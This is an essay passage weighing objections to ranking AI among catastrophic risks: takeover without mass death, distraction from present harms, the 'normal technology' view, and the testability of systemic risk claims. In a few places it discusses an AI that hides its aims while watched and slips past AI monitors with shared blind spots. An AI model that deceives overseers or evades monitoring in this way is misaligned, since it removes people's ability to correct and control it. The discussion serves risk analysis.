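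The Observatory's other criticism is that AI could take control without killing many people. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI system could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, if that was its aim.

The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already spent four days invading their country and was ready to occupy it, so an AI system would need something that could do what that army did. But the critics are right that a takeover does not require mass death. As another commenter pointed out, RAND deliberately limited its study to extinction, so its findings give little reason to lower estimates of a permanent loss of control.

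### Does fear of AI draw attention from other harms?

Some critics worry less about whether a ranking of AI is accurate than about how it affects public priorities. They think that money and attention for dealing with risks are limited, and that warnings of an AI catastrophe use up a significant share that would do more good if it went to addressing climate damage or the harms AI already causes.

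This worry became prominent in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also argues for dealing with more urgent AI harms first, especially as researchers have fewer resources. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects partly on grounds of power, arguing that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy countries' fears about human survival can draw attention away from harms to people in poorer ones, such as the misinformation that has already damaged politics in Kenya.

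The best-tested claim so far is that warnings distract the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants rated AI's capabilities. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter, and in the third they did both.

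The headlines about human survival made people more worried about catastrophe. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their concern about present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which is the kind of distraction that critics fear. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

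This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public concern. It is weaker evidence about governments, newspapers and charities, which have to divide fixed budgets and limited time. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on flood defences. Hoes and Gilardi also measured how important people considered other social problems, but their main article reports no result for climate change. A more direct test would check whether funders that began funding AI safety reduced their climate grants relative to similar funders that didn't.

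Even if concern about AI causes some distraction, it might still be justified. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics including *Nature*, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study an AI takeover, but it isn't enough to determine how much a government should spend, because climate change and nuclear war could also be disastrous. Robock and McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, evidently did not see concern about AI as a threat to work on the climate.

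### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more ambitious case for shifting attention in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI, like electricity, to change society a great deal but at a pace institutions can manage. They consider an AI takeover by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when it may really be zero and research could show this. They think an AI takeover is such a risk. The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a similar case. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further observations could settle which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade would be different, because it would mostly reflect decisions and accidents that have not happened yet.

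This distinction between the two threats is useful, but it does not show that the AI risk is small. Astronomers took the asteroid seriously before they knew whether it would hit Earth, and they had an agreed way to find out. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the risk from AI. The distinction is therefore a clearer argument for funding research than for ranking AI below nuclear war.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt an AI takeover mainly because organisations test technology on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get the chance to take over the world's factories.

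That is a good answer to the fear that an AI system will misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker answer to the fear that it will understand them, behave well while people are watching and pursue other aims later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat this as an engineering problem. They note that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. Both are advantages, though an AI monitor that shares the model's blind spots may miss its deception.

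If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the systemic view needs adjusting but not abandoning. Harms such as inequality, job losses and mass surveillance would matter more than an AI takeover, because they come from people and companies using AI for their own purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these harms with Kasirzadeh's accumulative AI risk, but they blame the ordinary course of capitalism more than attackers and think an existential outcome is unlikely. AI would mainly amplify other risks, and would be less deadly than some systemic researchers fear.

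The two views of AI can also lead to opposite policies. A government that fears a superintelligent system may want only a few closely supervised companies to build powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would concentrate power and make more organisations dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all. They favour spreading defensive tools widely, but concede that open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Some measures, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever view is right.

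In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI tool, but a criminal can immediately use it to attack the hospital. They still prefer resilience to limits on who can use AI, because they think such limits would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. They also admit that the US government has been poor at the ordinary legislation and coordination that resilience requires.

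Events in autumn 2026 gave mixed support to their optimism about defence. AI helped researchers find the flaws in PHP so that website operators could repair them, but the hurried repairs disrupted some systems.

*AI is not normal technology* raises a different objection. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to the truth about how slowly jobs will change by 2035, but argues that the important question is whether AI could transform human life more than any earlier technology. It names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic danger. Such a weapon could be released before AI has spread through the economy, so evidence about jobs has little bearing on this danger.

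### Does "everything is connected" predict anything?

The remaining objection is to the systemic method itself, especially the idea of a polycrisis. In a connected world, someone can usually find a link between two crises after they have happened. If an analyst can say that a drought made war more likely when war follows, and that the country was resilient when peace follows, the theory has not predicted either outcome. The same problem applies to AI, because so many organisations use it that a determined writer could connect it with almost any disaster.

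The historian Niall Ferguson made a version of this complaint in January 2023, when he dismissed the polycrisis as just history happening. The economist Noah Smith had argued a few months earlier that people who use the term overlook how economies absorb shocks. Problems can also cancel each other out. For example, a recession in one large country lowers the world price of oil, which helps countries short of fuel because of a war. Someone who lists only harmful links will predict too many catastrophes.

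Only one of the five technology outages in a single week of November 2026 had a documented link to AI, yet it would have been easy to describe the whole week as an AI polycrisis.

Researchers can reply that their definition does lead to a prediction, because crises form a polycrisis only if they do more harm together than they would have done separately. Suppose drought alone raises a country's yearly deaths by 2 per 10,000 people, and a sudden loss of food imports alone raises them by 3. Countries that suffer both should see a rise of about 5 if the harms merely add up, and a clearly larger rise if the two crises make each other worse. If the average rise across dozens of comparable countries that suffer both turned out to be 5 or less, researchers would have to give up the claim that these two crises interact harmfully.

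The approach has passed one modest test at the global level, since the model in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* matched past events better with links between risks than without them. Predicting future events would be a harder test. Researchers could publish a map of links with estimated strengths, then use it to predict which crises will follow which over the next five years. The links would improve the forecast only if it were more accurate than one that treated each threat separately.

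For AI, the test should separate a cascade from a common cause. If a widely used model stopped working for a day, the companies that relied on it would have trouble from that common cause alone. If the trouble also cascaded, their suppliers and customers, including those that don't use the model, should have more failures than similar companies elsewhere. If they didn't, the claim that AI faults spread through the economy would look much weaker.

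Some people who expect an AI takeover face the same difficulty. A model that behaves well in every test might be safe, or it might be hiding its aims until it has more power. Unless these people say in advance what evidence would reassure them, their view can also fit any result. Confident claims on both sides therefore deserve distrust if they don't lead to testable predictions. Looking for links between the risks is still useful, because a map of possible connections can suggest what to measure even before it yields any predictions.

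### How would these objections change AI's ranking?

Only the takeover objection would clearly raise AI's ranking. If a hostile AI system could defeat the defences of even a healthy society, AI would rise most in rankings based on the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control. Whether it ranked first would still depend on how likely such a system was.

If the RAND objection is right, AI moves down in a ranking of extinction risks but much less in a ranking by expected deaths, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start could kill billions of people without killing everyone. Both objections could be right if an AI system took control and left most people alive. AI would then rank low as an extinction risk but high as an existential risk.

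If the distraction objection is right, AI should be a lower priority for additional money and attention, provided that work on AI really does take them from more useful work. The objection does not affect how dangerous AI is. If AI is a normal technology, it would rank lower overall as a risk, because a takeover would be less likely and the remaining harms less deadly. Everyday social harms would then rank above a takeover among AI risks.

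If an analyst took the objection about testability seriously and ignored every link whose strength nobody has measured, AI would lose most of its role as an amplifier of nuclear war and food crises. Climate change would probably lose more, since much of the case for a climate catastrophe depends on contested links with conflict and weak government. Nuclear war would lose least, because physical models support much of the chain from burning cities to failed harvests. AI would therefore look less serious relative to nuclear war but could look more serious relative to climate change, provided the analyst still accepted expert opinion as evidence for the risk of an AI takeover.
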